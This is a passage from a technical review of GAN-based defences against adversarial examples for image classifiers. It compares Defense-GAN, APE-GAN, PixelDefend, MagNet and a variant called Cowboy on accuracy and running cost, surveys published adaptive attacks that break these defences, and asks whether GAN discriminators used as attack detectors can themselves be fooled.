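The comparison is still fair to Defense-GAN if both methods used the same GAN and the same number of starts. But it doesn't show whether the discriminator would help a well-tuned search. Going from one start to ten added 39 points in Samangouei and colleagues' test, while the discriminator added 4 on the same dataset and type of attack. Part of the discriminator's benefit may come from improving searches that more starts would have improved anyway. Cowboy's 0.78 is also below every other group's MNIST figure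 for plain Defense-GAN.

In the original tests, accuracy was higher on both datasets under white-box attacks, where the attacker has the classifier's weights, than when the attacker had only a substitute. It should be no higher, because an attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker with a substitute can. This suggests that the white-box attacks made poor use of what the attacker knew. Attacks designed against Defense-GAN reduce accuracy much further, to 55% in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and to between 3% and 5% in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017).

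### Damage to clean images

Santhanam and Grnarova don't report what cleaning does to images that nobody has attacked. *Invert and Defend*, two of whose authors had also worked on Defense-GAN, gives these figures for Defense-GAN:

| Dataset | Clean images, no cleaning | Clean images after cleaning | FGSM images after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
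| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy after cleaning was nearly the same with and without an attack, so cleaning removed almost all of the attack's effect. But it also cut the classifier's accuracy by more than half. The generator, rather than the perturbation, limits accuracy there. Wang, Miller and Kesidis likewise found that Defense-GAN's reconstructions had lost so much detail that they couldn't recognise the objects.

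Cleaning worked better on the faces because the task was only to tell men from women, which requires only a rough likeness. Samangouei and colleagues got similar results on the same task, with 91% to 93% accuracy after FGSM and 75% to 82% after the Carlini-Wagner attack. A system that had to recognise individual people would probably lose much more accuracy.

A better GAN should reduce the damage. In Santhanam and Grnarova's SVHN test, accuracy rose unevenly as the GAN trained, for every number of cleaning steps they tried. They attribute the dips to the instability of GAN training, so the last saved copy of the GAN may not be the best one. The experiment doesn't show where the improvement would level off.

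Besides generating realistic images, the system must find a latent code that reproduces the image it receives. In *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024) cleaned images with StyleGAN2, a much stronger GAN that uses several latent codes per image. Their method keeps most of the codes for coarse features, such as the shape of a face, and largely replaces those for fine detail with random ones. The encoders that supplied the codes reproduced images imperfectly, so the researchers used StyleGAN2 only for the easy tasks of telling men from women and sorting cars into four body types. For the harder task of telling 100 people apart, they switched to a variational autoencoder that reconstructed images more precisely.

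### Running cost

Published times per image for Defense-GAN vary more than 20-fold. With 200 steps and ten starts, Samangouei and colleagues needed 0.68 seconds per image, and Li and Ji needed 0.44. Hwang and colleagues took 14.8 seconds for a batch of 128 digits, or 0.12 seconds each. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise* (2021) reports 2.8 seconds per image with 100 steps and ten starts, which was so slow that the researchers tested only 1,000 of their 10,000 images. Hardware and the degree of parallel processing probably explain most of the difference.

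Extra starts add little time only while the graphics card has spare capacity. Going from ten to twenty starts added 22% to Samangouei and colleagues' time per image, but it nearly doubled Li and Ji's total time for 1,000 images, from 442 to 876 seconds.

Averaging over a batch also hides the delay for a single image. Hwang and colleagues report an average of 0.12 seconds per image, but each image has to wait for the whole 14.8-second search to finish, which is too slow for a car that needs an answer sooner. When they limited Defense-GAN to one second, its accuracy on MNIST digits attacked with FGSM fell from 85% to 69%. Their own cleaner, a variational autoencoder that needs no search, took 0.11 seconds per batch and reached 81%. *DBLP* (2025), a diffusion-based cleaner designed for speed, takes 0.2 seconds per image.

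Cowboy's 5,000 steps would take roughly 14 seconds per image, but the detector can avoid most of that time because only the images it flags need cleaning. If it flags 2.3% of real images, as in the invented example of a detector with an AUROC of 92%, cleaning takes an average of about 0.3 seconds per real image, although each flagged image still takes the full 14 seconds.

### What the evaluation leaves out

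The most serious omission is the perturbation budget, ε. Samangouei and colleagues found that Defense-GAN's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell from 88% at an ε of 0.1 to 51% at 0.3. Without ε, readers can't tell whether Cowboy's 0.44 on that dataset is poor for a moderate attack or fair for a severe one.

The accuracy figures have no error bars. With 10,000 test images, the random choice of images shifts an accuracy near 0.44 by only about half a percentage point. Random starting codes and differences between training runs can matter more. When Samangouei and colleagues repeated their measurements on attacked Fashion-MNIST images, accuracy varied by up to 2.6 points either way, more than Cowboy's mean gain of 2.0 points on that dataset. The gains on CIFAR-10 are larger and therefore more convincing.

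Santhanam and Grnarova also omit the values of σ, which makes the results hard to reproduce, and any attack designed to survive cleaning.

### Detection and cleaning together

Cowboy's two halves were never tested as one system, but their combined accuracy is easy to estimate. Suppose the detector flags a share $f$ of real images. If the classifier's accuracy on real images is $A$ without cleaning and $A'$ after it, then its accuracy in the full system is

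$$(1-f)\,A + f\,A'$$

The same formula works for attacked images if $f$ is replaced with the share of attacks the detector catches. It assumes that cleaning affects flagged images the same way as any others. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, using the hypothetical detector's error rates and the accuracies from *Invert and Defend*. In that paper, the undefended classifier's accuracy under FGSM was 0.16.

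| What the system cleans | Real images flagged | Attacks caught | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 95% | 16% |
| Images below the average attacked score (Cowboy's rule) | 2.3% | 50% | 94% | 30% |
| Images below the halfway point | 16% | 84% | 87% | 39% |
| Images below the average real score | 50% | 97.7% | 70% | 42% |
| Everything (Defense-GAN) | 100% | 100% | 44% | 43% |

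Cowboy's rule lowers accuracy by 1.2 points on real images and raises it by 13.5 points on attacked ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 8% of inputs are attacked. An operator might accept lower accuracy on real images to prevent a dangerous error, but 30% accuracy under attack is little protection. Catching more attacks helps less and less, because even a perfect detector can't raise accuracy on attacked images above the 43% possible with cleaning.

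On MNIST, cleaning every digit lowers accuracy on real images by one percentage point and raises accuracy under FGSM from 18% to 83%, so a detector adds almost nothing except saved time. A detector is most useful for colour photographs, where cleaning reduces accuracy on real images the most and recovers the least accuracy under attack.

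## Does the cleaning step survive an attacker who knows about it?

The cleaning step has not survived such an attacker in the cases that researchers have tested. Attacks designed against Defense-GAN cut its accuracy on MNIST from over 90% to between 3% and 5%, and other attacks defeated APE-GAN and PixelDefend. Defense-GAN looked safe at first because its long search makes gradients hard to use, which hinders standard attacks. Images that fool the classifier still exist, however. Nobody appears to have published an attack designed against Cowboy, but its extra discriminator term would probably not stop one.

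### Hidden gradients

If a cleaner $g$ comes before the classifier $f$, an attacker using PGD needs the gradient of the whole system, $f(g(x))$. In Defense-GAN, $g$ is a search with hundreds of steps, each of which computes a new latent code from the previous code and the input, so the attacker has to trace a pixel's effect through all of them. Samangouei and colleagues argued that this takes a prohibitive amount of computation as the number of steps grows, and they listed this difficulty among the method's strengths.

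The gradient from such a calculation may also be useless. If every step enlarges a small change in the code by 5%, a change at the first step grows about 17,000-fold after 200 steps. The gradient is then enormous but accurate only over a tiny distance. If every step shrinks the change by 5%, less than 0.004% of it remains.

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner call such gradients obfuscated, or hidden, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The three causes are long computations, operations without a usable slope (such as rounding), and randomness in the defence.

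The four-pixel classifier that labels images "cat" or "dog" shows why hiding the gradient doesn't make a classifier safer. Suppose a cleaner first rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to the image (0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5) now has no effect, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the image as it is. But the attacked image from the earlier example, (0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6), passes through the rounding unchanged, and the classifier still labels it "dog". Robust accuracy depends on whether such an image exists within the perturbation budget, even if an attacker can't use the gradient to find it.

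Samangouei and colleagues tried attacks that used gradients through the search. With FGSM, one classifier's accuracy on MNIST was 94.7% when the search had 25 steps and 98.8% when it had 200. They concluded that a longer search makes the defence more robust. But a longer search also reproduces digits better. In their tests of another classifier, accuracy on unattacked digits rose from 92.7% to 98.6% between 25 and 200 steps. Accuracy under attack could therefore have risen even if the longer search did nothing to weaken the attack.

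Their results with the Carlini-Wagner attack should have been a warning that the attack wasn't working properly. Athalye and colleagues point out that it had no limit on the size of the perturbation, yet it fooled the most vulnerable classifier only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. Without a limit, an attacker can turn a 7 into a clear 3, so a working attack should always succeed.

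Making an attack slower doesn't make a defence more robust. Athalye and colleagues argue that if attacks succeed equally often against two defences, the one that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than the one that takes one second.

### PixelDefend and APE-GAN

A cleaner's output is supposed to look much like its input. An attacker can therefore estimate the gradient by pretending that the cleaner returns the image unchanged:

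$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

The attacker still runs the real cleaner, then works out how the *cleaned* image would have to change to raise the loss, and makes that change to the input. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Each estimate is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to average out over many steps.

PixelDefend replaces an image with a more probable one nearby. BPDA reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% with ε at 0.031. Song and colleagues had reported 46%, but they had dismissed attacks on the whole system because of the computation required and vanishing gradients. Adding PixelDefend to a classifier already trained on adversarial examples did not make it more robust.

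APE-GAN cleans an image in a single pass, so an attacker can compute gradients directly through it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, applied their existing attack to the cleaner and classifier together, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. It succeeded on every image they tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average $L_2$ norm of the perturbation rose from 2.04 without the cleaner to 2.17 with it on MNIST, and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

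The cleaner made the attacked images worse, increasing their average distance from the originals from 4.3 to 5.8 and making faint lines from the attack more pronounced. The paper doesn't state which dataset these distances come from, and 4.3 matches neither of the average norms above, so only the comparison between the two distances is informative. Still, the increase shows that APE-GAN's training to reproduce the clean original didn't carry over to perturbations chosen to mislead it.

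Keeping the cleaner's weights secret may not help much. Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet on the assumption that the attacker didn't know its weights. They trained their own versions of its autoencoders, created adversarial images against those, and then tested the images on MagNet itself. The attacks succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

### Adversarial images inside the generator's range

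Athalye and colleagues tested Defense-GAN in two ways. They first assumed perfect projection, which leaves any image the generator can produce unchanged, so the attacker needs to find a generated image that is close to the real digit but that the classifier gets wrong.

They searched for a latent code that minimises

$$\lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ is large while the classifier still gives the right label, and $c$ sets its weight. This avoids the problem of hidden gradients because the attacker has to trace the gradient only through the generator and the classifier, and never through the defender's search.

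The attack succeeded on every digit. Fooling the undefended classifier took a perturbation with an average norm of 1.45. Fooling it with an image in the generator's range took a perturbation 1.46 times as large, or about 2.1. Perfect projection onto that range would therefore force the attacker to use a somewhat larger perturbation, but robust accuracy would still be 0% if perturbations of that size were allowed.

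The factor of 1.46 is well below the 3.6 that *The Dimpled Manifold Model* reported for MNIST attacks restricted to the data manifold. The experiments differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that a generator's range isn't the same as the data manifold. *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) found "holes" in the latent space of such defences, where codes produce images unlike the training data. An attacker can use these images in addition to realistic digits.

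### Imperfect projection as accidental protection

These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search takes a limited number of steps from random starting codes, so it rarely returns exactly the image it received. The attacker carefully placed that image on the wrong side of a decision boundary, but the search usually settles on a slightly different generated image, and the change is often enough for the classifier to label it correctly.

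The real defence was thus harder to attack because it did its job badly. A better search would have returned the attacker's image intact.

In their second test, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to attack the actual search. Accuracy fell to 55%, with a perturbation norm of up to about 4.0. Samangouei and colleagues had reported accuracies of 96% to 99% under FGSM with ε at 0.3, which has a norm of about 8.4. The attack that took the search into account therefore lowered accuracy far more, with a perturbation less than half as large.

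Even so, the attack failed on more than half of the digits. Athalye and colleagues examined seven defences with hidden gradients from one 2018 conference, and broke six completely and Defense-GAN only partly. The slides for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* list Defense-GAN as a challenge for other researchers.

### Pairs of latent codes

Ajil Jalal, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues address this challenge in the 2019 version of *The Robust Manifold Defense*. They begin with a simple scheme called invert-and-classify, which adds one check to Defense-GAN. It rejects any input whose distance from the generated image found by the search is $\eta$ (eta) or more.

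Suppose that a real image $x$ and an attacked version $x'$, at most ε apart, both pass this check. The search has replaced them with $G(z)$ and $G(z')$, each within η of its input. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between the two replacements can't exceed the length of the route through $x$ and $x'$:

$$\lVert G(z) - G(z') \rVert \le \lVert G(z) - x \rVert + \lVert x - x' \rVert + \lVert x' - G(z') \rVert \le 2\eta + \epsilon$$

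For example, if η is 1 and ε is 1.5, an attack can change the label only if there are two generated images at most 3.5 apart that the classifier labels differently. Jalal and colleagues search for such pairs directly by looking for two codes whose images are within this distance of each other but whose classifier outputs differ as much as possible.

If no such pair existed, invert-and-classify would be safe at that budget, even with an imperfect search, as long as each replacement was within η of its input. But finding a pair doesn't prove that invert-and-classify is unsafe, because neither image has to be close to a real one. The researchers call the attack "overpowered" for this reason.

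They ran the attack on a classifier that tells men's faces from women's. About 93% of the pairs it found met the distance limit, and the classifier gave the two faces different labels in 57% of those. Yet none of these images changed the label when run through the full system with its real search because, as with the digits, imperfect projection gave accidental protection.

To attack Defense-GAN itself, Jalal and colleagues had to start from a given test digit, so they searched for one code instead of a pair. The generated image had to be within a norm of about 4.0 of the digit, the same budget as in the earlier test. It also had to fool the classifier on average after they added random noise, which imitates the unpredictable shift caused by Defense-GAN's search. An image that meets this second condition lies well inside a region that the classifier gets wrong, so moving it slightly doesn't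 restore the right label.

| Attack on Defense-GAN (MNIST) | Search settings | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, from Athalye and colleagues | Athalye and colleagues' own | 55% |
| Single code with added noise | Athalye and colleagues' own (20,000 steps, 20 starts) | 3% |
| Single code with added noise | Original (200 steps, 10 starts) | 5% |

The short original search makes reconstructions more variable, which accidentally protected Defense-GAN until the attackers tried several noise levels for each image. That left Defense-GAN only two percentage points better off.

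An attack counts as successful in these figures if it stays within the distance limit and changes the classifier's label. A norm of 4.0 is enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white, so some of the attacked digits may also look different to a person. The 3% figure could therefore be slightly too low, but this can't explain the fall from over 90%.

### Attacks that follow the search

Chen and colleagues later showed that an attacker can get useful gradients from the search after all, because the input affects the final code mostly through the last few steps. Suppose that each step halves the distance between the current code and the best one. The input's influence through each step is then half its influence through the next, so the last five steps account for $1 - (1/2)^5$, or 97%, of its effect on the final code. Their attack runs the search to the end, then traces the gradient back through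 only the last few steps. They prove that this approximates the true gradient if the search has reached its best code and the steps are small enough.

They compared it with BPDA as an attack on Defense-GAN, using a simplified MNIST task of telling 3s from 5s. The table gives the average norm of the perturbation each attack needed, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1.

| Length of the latent code | BPDA | Attack through the last steps |
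|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.60 | 5.76 |
| 16 | 9.24 | 5.64 |
| 32 | 7.13 | 5.57 |

Shortening the code from 32 numbers to 8 makes the defence only 3% harder to fool with the stronger attack, but 63% harder with BPDA. BPDA assumes that the cleaner returns nearly the same image, and a generator with a short code can't do that. A poor generator therefore makes BPDA fail and the defence look better than it is.

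*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports the same limitation for other cleaners. BPDA works well against blurring and JPEG compression, which change clean images little, and poorly against diffusion models, which change them more. The paper also finds that cleaners rarely restore the classifier's original response to an image and more often weaken the perturbation or redirect its effect.

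Until recently, attackers also used approximate gradients because computing exact ones usually meant storing every step of the cleaning process, which took too much memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, store only the intermediate images and recompute the rest when needed, which takes longer but makes exact gradients practical. One cleaner they tested moves an image in small random steps towards images to which a model assigns high probability. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86% without an attack and 6% with one. For a diffusion-based cleaner, accuracy was 62% under an earlier attack and 43% under the exact-gradient attack. Both figures come from the same checking procedure, so the difference is due to the attacks.

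Defense-GAN's failure is typical of defences that run an optimisation for each input. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine of them, seven of which clean the image. All nine had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. In the worst cases, accuracy fell from a reported 65% to 13% and from a reported 51% to 4%. Four of the defences made an already robust classifier less robust. All nine took longer to run than the classifier alone, by a factor of between 2 and 518.

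### Training the classifier on latent pairs

Jalal and colleagues also used their attack to build a stronger classifier. The attack finds pairs of nearly identical images that the classifier labels differently, and the classifier is then trained to give both images the same output. Ordinary adversarial training, as in the work of Mądry and colleagues, searches for attacked images around each training image. Searching over pairs of latent codes can also find weaknesses away from the training images, and it is easier because a latent code has far fewer numbers than an image.

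Training started with a classifier that had already had adversarial training. It then alternated about ten times between a small correction based on 50 latent pairs and several more rounds of ordinary adversarial training. The generator for the digits came from a variational autoencoder instead of a GAN. With too many pairs, the classifier learned the generator's flaws, and its accuracy on real digits could fall to chance.

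The table gives accuracy on MNIST test digits attacked with 40 steps of PGD. TRADES was then a leading form of adversarial training.

| Limit on the $L_2$ norm | Adversarial training | TRADES | With latent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

In 2019 this was the best known result against PGD at a norm of 1.5. But the second row is suspicious, because raising the limit to 2.5 lowered the accuracy of the other two classifiers by 14 and 22 percentage points and of this one by only one point. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign of hidden gradients, since a much larger budget should make attacks much more successful. The classifier may be that robust, but the published tests used only PGD, so a stronger attack might do better.

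The method also needs a good generator. If real images are far from its range, η has to be large, and the classifier must then give the same output for pairs that show different things. On the faces, training reduced the share of pairs with different labels from 57% to 22%, which still left many weaknesses.

This approach gives up on cleaning. The generator helps to train the classifier, and afterwards the classifier labels the input itself.

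### What this means for Cowboy

Cowboy adds the discriminator's score to the search objective, so even a perfect search might change an image that is already in the generator's range. The search could return another image with a higher score, though the objective limits how far that image can be from the original.

Suppose that the attacker submits a generated image $x' = G(z')$ with discriminator score $s$. At the code $z'$ the reconstruction error is zero, so Santhanam and Grnarova's objective equals $-\log s$. A perfect search returns a code $\hat z$ whose objective is no higher than that. Since the discriminator term can't be negative, the reconstruction term alone can't exceed $-\log s$ either, which gives

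$$\lVert G(\hat z) - x' \rVert_2 \le \sigma \sqrt{-2 \log s}$$

The table shows this maximum distance for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.

| σ | Score 0.9 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 3.53 | 5.38 |

In the first test of Defense-GAN, the attacked digits were at a distance of about 2.1 from the originals. With σ at 0.3, Cowboy's perfect search could move an attacked digit by only a small fraction of that distance, even if the discriminator gave it a low score. A larger σ allows bigger moves, but not necessarily towards the right digit, and would also change more clean images into something else.

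An attacker can reduce the pull further by choosing a generated image that already scores well. Such images should be common, because GAN training pushes the generator to produce them.

Cowboy's actual search is imperfect, with 5,000 steps from a single random start, so it may offer the same accidental protection as Defense-GAN's. An attacker could plan for this in the same way, by looking for an image that stays misclassified when it changes slightly. The discriminator adds only one more network to each step, so it doesn't hide the gradient much better either. Chen and colleagues wrote their attack for any objective that measures how well a code matches an image, which includes Cowboy's.

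This argument rests on the objective and on attacks on similar defences. No published attack on Cowboy itself appears to exist, so nobody knows how much accuracy would remain. Running the old attacks on it unchanged wouldn't settle the question. *Keep It Real* (2025) criticises another improved defence for being tested only against the attack that had broken its predecessor. Even tailored attacks by a defence's own developers may not be enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked against all of them.

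For now, Cowboy's published accuracies are upper limits on its robust accuracy at the attack budgets used. Santhanam and Grnarova tested it with oblivious attacks, which are made without knowledge of the defense. An attacker who knows about the defense can use those same attacks, and so will do at least as well.

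## Can the discriminator itself be fooled?

A discriminator can be fooled because it is an ordinary neural network. An attacker can follow its gradient to raise an image's score, just as FGSM follows a classifier's gradient to change a label. In Cowboy, an image that scores above the threshold goes straight to the classifier, so raising the score also lets the attacker avoid the cleaning step. Attacks on other discriminators and detectors suggest that this would work.

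### A few steps are enough

In *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2020) trained a DCGAN on MNIST and then attacked its discriminator with PGD. The attack took an average of 3.2 steps to make the discriminator rate a generated image as real, and 3.88 to make it rate a real image as generated. The altered images looked the same as the originals. Cowboy's GANs also follow the DCGAN design.

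To fool Cowboy, an attacker needs the first kind of change, which raises the score. The experiment doesn't show how large a perturbation this takes, because the paper gives the number of steps but not their total size. The generated images also came from a generator that hadn't finished training. But the attacker's task is easier in one respect, because they start from a real image, which usually scores high already. They only have to keep the score from falling while they change the label.

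GAN researchers study this weakness because a generator can exploit it during training. Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, argue that a generator can learn patterns that raise the score without making its images more realistic. When the discriminator learns to recognise one such pattern, the generator finds another, and training drags on. To take an image's score from about 0 to about 1, the generator's weights $w$ must change by at least roughly

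$$\lVert \Delta w \rVert \gtrsim \frac{1}{L_D L_G}$$

where $L_D$ is the most the score can change per unit of change in the image, and $L_G$ is the most the image can change per unit of change in the weights. If $L_G$ is 10 and $L_D$ is 100, a weight change of 0.001 may be enough. With $L_D$ at 1, it takes at least 0.1. In their experiments, GAN training converged three to seven times faster when the discriminator trained on attacked images, which fits this account.

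Cowboy's cleaning search could have the same problem. It uses the discriminator's gradient to choose a latent code, so it may produce an image that scores well because of such a pattern and not because it looks like a digit.

### Making the discriminator harder to fool

The simplest remedy is to limit how steeply the discriminator's score can change with its input. A gradient penalty adds a term to the loss that discourages steep gradients. Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weights so that the layer can't enlarge the difference between any two inputs. Liu and Hsieh point out that both methods give some protection against attacks, but that too tight a limit restricts what the discriminator can learn.

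The effect on the generator depends on which penalty is used. Li and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images and is lower for better generators. For a Wasserstein GAN on CIFAR-10, the standard gradient penalty improved the FID from 29.4 to 26.0, while a stricter one that pushes the gradient towards zero worsened it to 43.1.

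Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019), in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*, penalise the effect of an attack directly. With $D$ as the raw output, before the final squeezing step, their penalty is

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_z \max_{\lVert v \rVert < \delta} \left( D(G(z)) - D(G(z)+v) \right)^2$$

The penalty ρ is the largest squared change in the discriminator's raw output that a perturbation $v$ of limited size can cause, averaged over generated images. A large enough weight λ on this penalty provably makes the optimal discriminator robust. A discriminator that always returns a raw output of 0 has no penalty, and its value under the ordinary GAN objective is −2 log 2. The optimal discriminator must do at least as well after λρ is subtracted, and the ordinary objective can't exceed zero, so λρ is at most 2 log 2, or about 1.39. With λ at 100, a perturbation can therefore change the raw output by no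 more than about 0.12 on average.

The guarantee covers only generated images, while someone attacking Cowboy would start from a real one. The penalty improved the generator, lowering the FID on CIFAR-10 from 34.3 to 24.1, compared with 30.2 for a gradient penalty. Zhou and Krähenbühl didn't test whether their penalty improves detection of attacked images.

Adversarial training is more direct. Li and colleagues perturb each real and generated image in one step, pushing the discriminator's output towards the average for the opposite group. They then train the discriminator on the perturbed images with their original labels. This made the discriminator much harder to fool, though PGD attacks still succeeded. PGD needed 37.36 steps instead of 3.2 to make a generated image pass as real, and 7.44 instead of 3.88 to make a real image pass as generated. (The paper's text describes this as a reduction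 in steps, but its numbers show an increase.)

This kind of training may make Cowboy's detector less effective. Li and colleagues, like Liu and Hsieh, train the discriminator to rate perturbed real images as real, but Cowboy's detector works only if such images get low scores. The training perturbations target the discriminator rather than a classifier, so it might still give low scores to ordinary adversarial images. But a discriminator trained to ignore one kind of small change could easily ignore others.

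Limiting the gradient creates a similar conflict. Suppose a real image has a raw score of 5, the threshold is 4, and the score can change by at most 1 per unit of $L_2$ distance. A perturbation with a norm below 1 then cannot trigger the detector. Carlini and Wagner needed an average norm of only 0.43 to make an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier give a wrong label of their choice. The detector must be steep enough for such a perturbation to push the score below the threshold, but that steepness also makes it easier for an attacker to raise the score again.

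For detection, it makes more sense to train on attacked images labelled as attacked. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) offers some evidence that a robustly trained discriminator can help with a related task, spotting images of unfamiliar things. It reports that almost all existing detectors did worse than chance when PGD could alter both familiar and unfamiliar images. A discriminator trained on such attacks did far better than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But the discriminator needed features from a robust network trained in advance, and real as well as generated examples of unfamiliar images. For Cowboy, the equivalent of those real examples would be attacked images, which it is meant to do without.

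Robustness around the training images may also fail to carry over to new ones. When Liu and Hsieh trained a classifier on attacked CIFAR-10 images, its gradients stayed small around the training images but kept growing around the test images. Adding generated images to the training data narrowed this gap. On 143 categories from ImageNet, the generated images raised accuracy under PGD from 8.3% to 13.7% at the largest perturbation size tested. These figures are for the part of the discriminator that predicts class labels, not its realness score, but they show that robust training was still far from solving the problem on varied photographs.

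### Fooling both networks with one image

To get past Cowboy's detector, an attacker needs a single image that is within the perturbation budget, that the classifier mislabels, and that the discriminator scores above the threshold.

The four-pixel classifier from earlier shows why this can still be easy. FGSM changed the image (0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6), which turned "cat" into "dog". Suppose a discriminator gives the original a raw score of 1 and flags anything below 0.5. Brightening the fourth pixel by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.8, and the other pixels don't affect it. The FGSM image scores 0.2, so the discriminator flags it. But if the attacker leaves the fourth pixel alone, the image is (0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5). The classifier's sum is −0.01, which still means "dog", and the discriminator's score stays at 1.

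The size of the perturbation needed to fool both the classifier and the discriminator depends on how similar their gradients are. If both networks are roughly linear near the image, the attacker can remove the part of the perturbation that lowers the discriminator's score and enlarge the rest to compensate. The $L_2$ norm then grows by a factor of $1/\sin\theta$, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The norm stays the same at 90°, grows by 15% at 60°, and doubles at 30°. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so the attacker usually has many other directions to use.

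For a real network, the attacker can minimise

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c\left[\ell_{\text{class}}(x') + \max(\tau - d(x'),\, 0)\right]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{class}}$ is high until the classifier makes the intended error, $d$ is the discriminator's raw output, τ is the threshold on the same scale, and $c$ sets the relative weight of the two goals. The last term becomes zero once the image passes the detector.

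This attack avoids Cowboy's generator and only has to fool the discriminator and the classifier, which both have ordinary gradients. But attacks on Defense-GAN had to find images that stayed adversarial after a long search. Adding the detector may therefore make the system easier to attack than it would be with projection alone, if the attacker knows about the defence.

### What happened to ten other detectors

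In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the preceding year, none of which was a GAN discriminator. Their attacks defeated all ten. Five added no robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, three added a little, and two added a meaningful amount only on simple datasets.

The table shows the average $L_2$ norm needed to cause a chosen wrong label, first without the detector and then with it.

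| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that looks at the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Density of the classifier's last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement when parts of the classifier switch off at random | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
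| The same | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The separate network most resembles Cowboy's discriminator, although it was trained on attacked images. It caught 98% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker ignored it, but every attack that took it into account succeeded, with a perturbation only about a tenth larger. Carlini and Wagner concluded that detectors built from neural networks were the least effective.

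Their attack added this detector to the classifier as an extra class. If the classifier's highest raw output is 8 and the detector's output is 0.5, the extra class gets (1 + 0.5) × 8 = 12, so the combined network labels the image adversarial. If the detector's output falls to −0.5, the extra class gets only 4, and the image keeps the classifier's label. With the two networks combined this way, an existing attack on classifiers could fool both at once.

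The same trick failed at first against the detector that measures disagreement, which still caught 60% of the attacked images. Carlini and Wagner then changed the objective so that the image had to fool many randomly reduced copies of the classifier, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. An attack may therefore fail only because the attacker chose a poor objective.

A detector based on principal component analysis, which describes images by their main patterns of variation, distinguished attacked MNIST digits from clean ones by their border pixels. These pixels are almost always black in MNIST, but attacks often brighten them slightly. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the detector's difference between clean and attacked images disappeared. A GAN's discriminator could learn the same shortcut, so Cowboy's low scores for attacked digits may partly reflect their borders.

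### Keeping the GAN secret

MagNet's developers claimed security only if the autoencoders' weights stayed secret, but Carlini and Wagner fooled it almost every time using autoencoders they had trained themselves. They used 32, different from the defender's 16, and looked for images that would pass all their detectors and still be misclassified after cleaning. They made their detectors stricter than MagNet's, flagging 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, to allow for differences between their autoencoders and MagNet's.

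MagNet only raised the average perturbation norm the attacks needed from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The attackers hadn't tuned the number of autoencoders or the margins, so they could probably have made the perturbations smaller.

An attacker who knows Cowboy's training data could likewise train several GANs and look for an image that all their discriminators score well above any plausible threshold. This might work less reliably than it did against MagNet, because Choi and colleagues' discriminators behaved alike only near the data. But an attacked image stays close to a real one, so the discriminators may still agree on it.

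The attacker may not need the same training images. In the study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half and trained one copy of the inner-layer detector on each half. Images that fooled one copy also fooled the other 84% of the time. Increasing the perturbation by 28% raised this to 98%. Secrecy therefore offers little protection for a GAN trained on a public dataset. It might help more with private data, such as a hospital's scans, if an attacker couldn't collect similar images.

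### How researchers test detectors now

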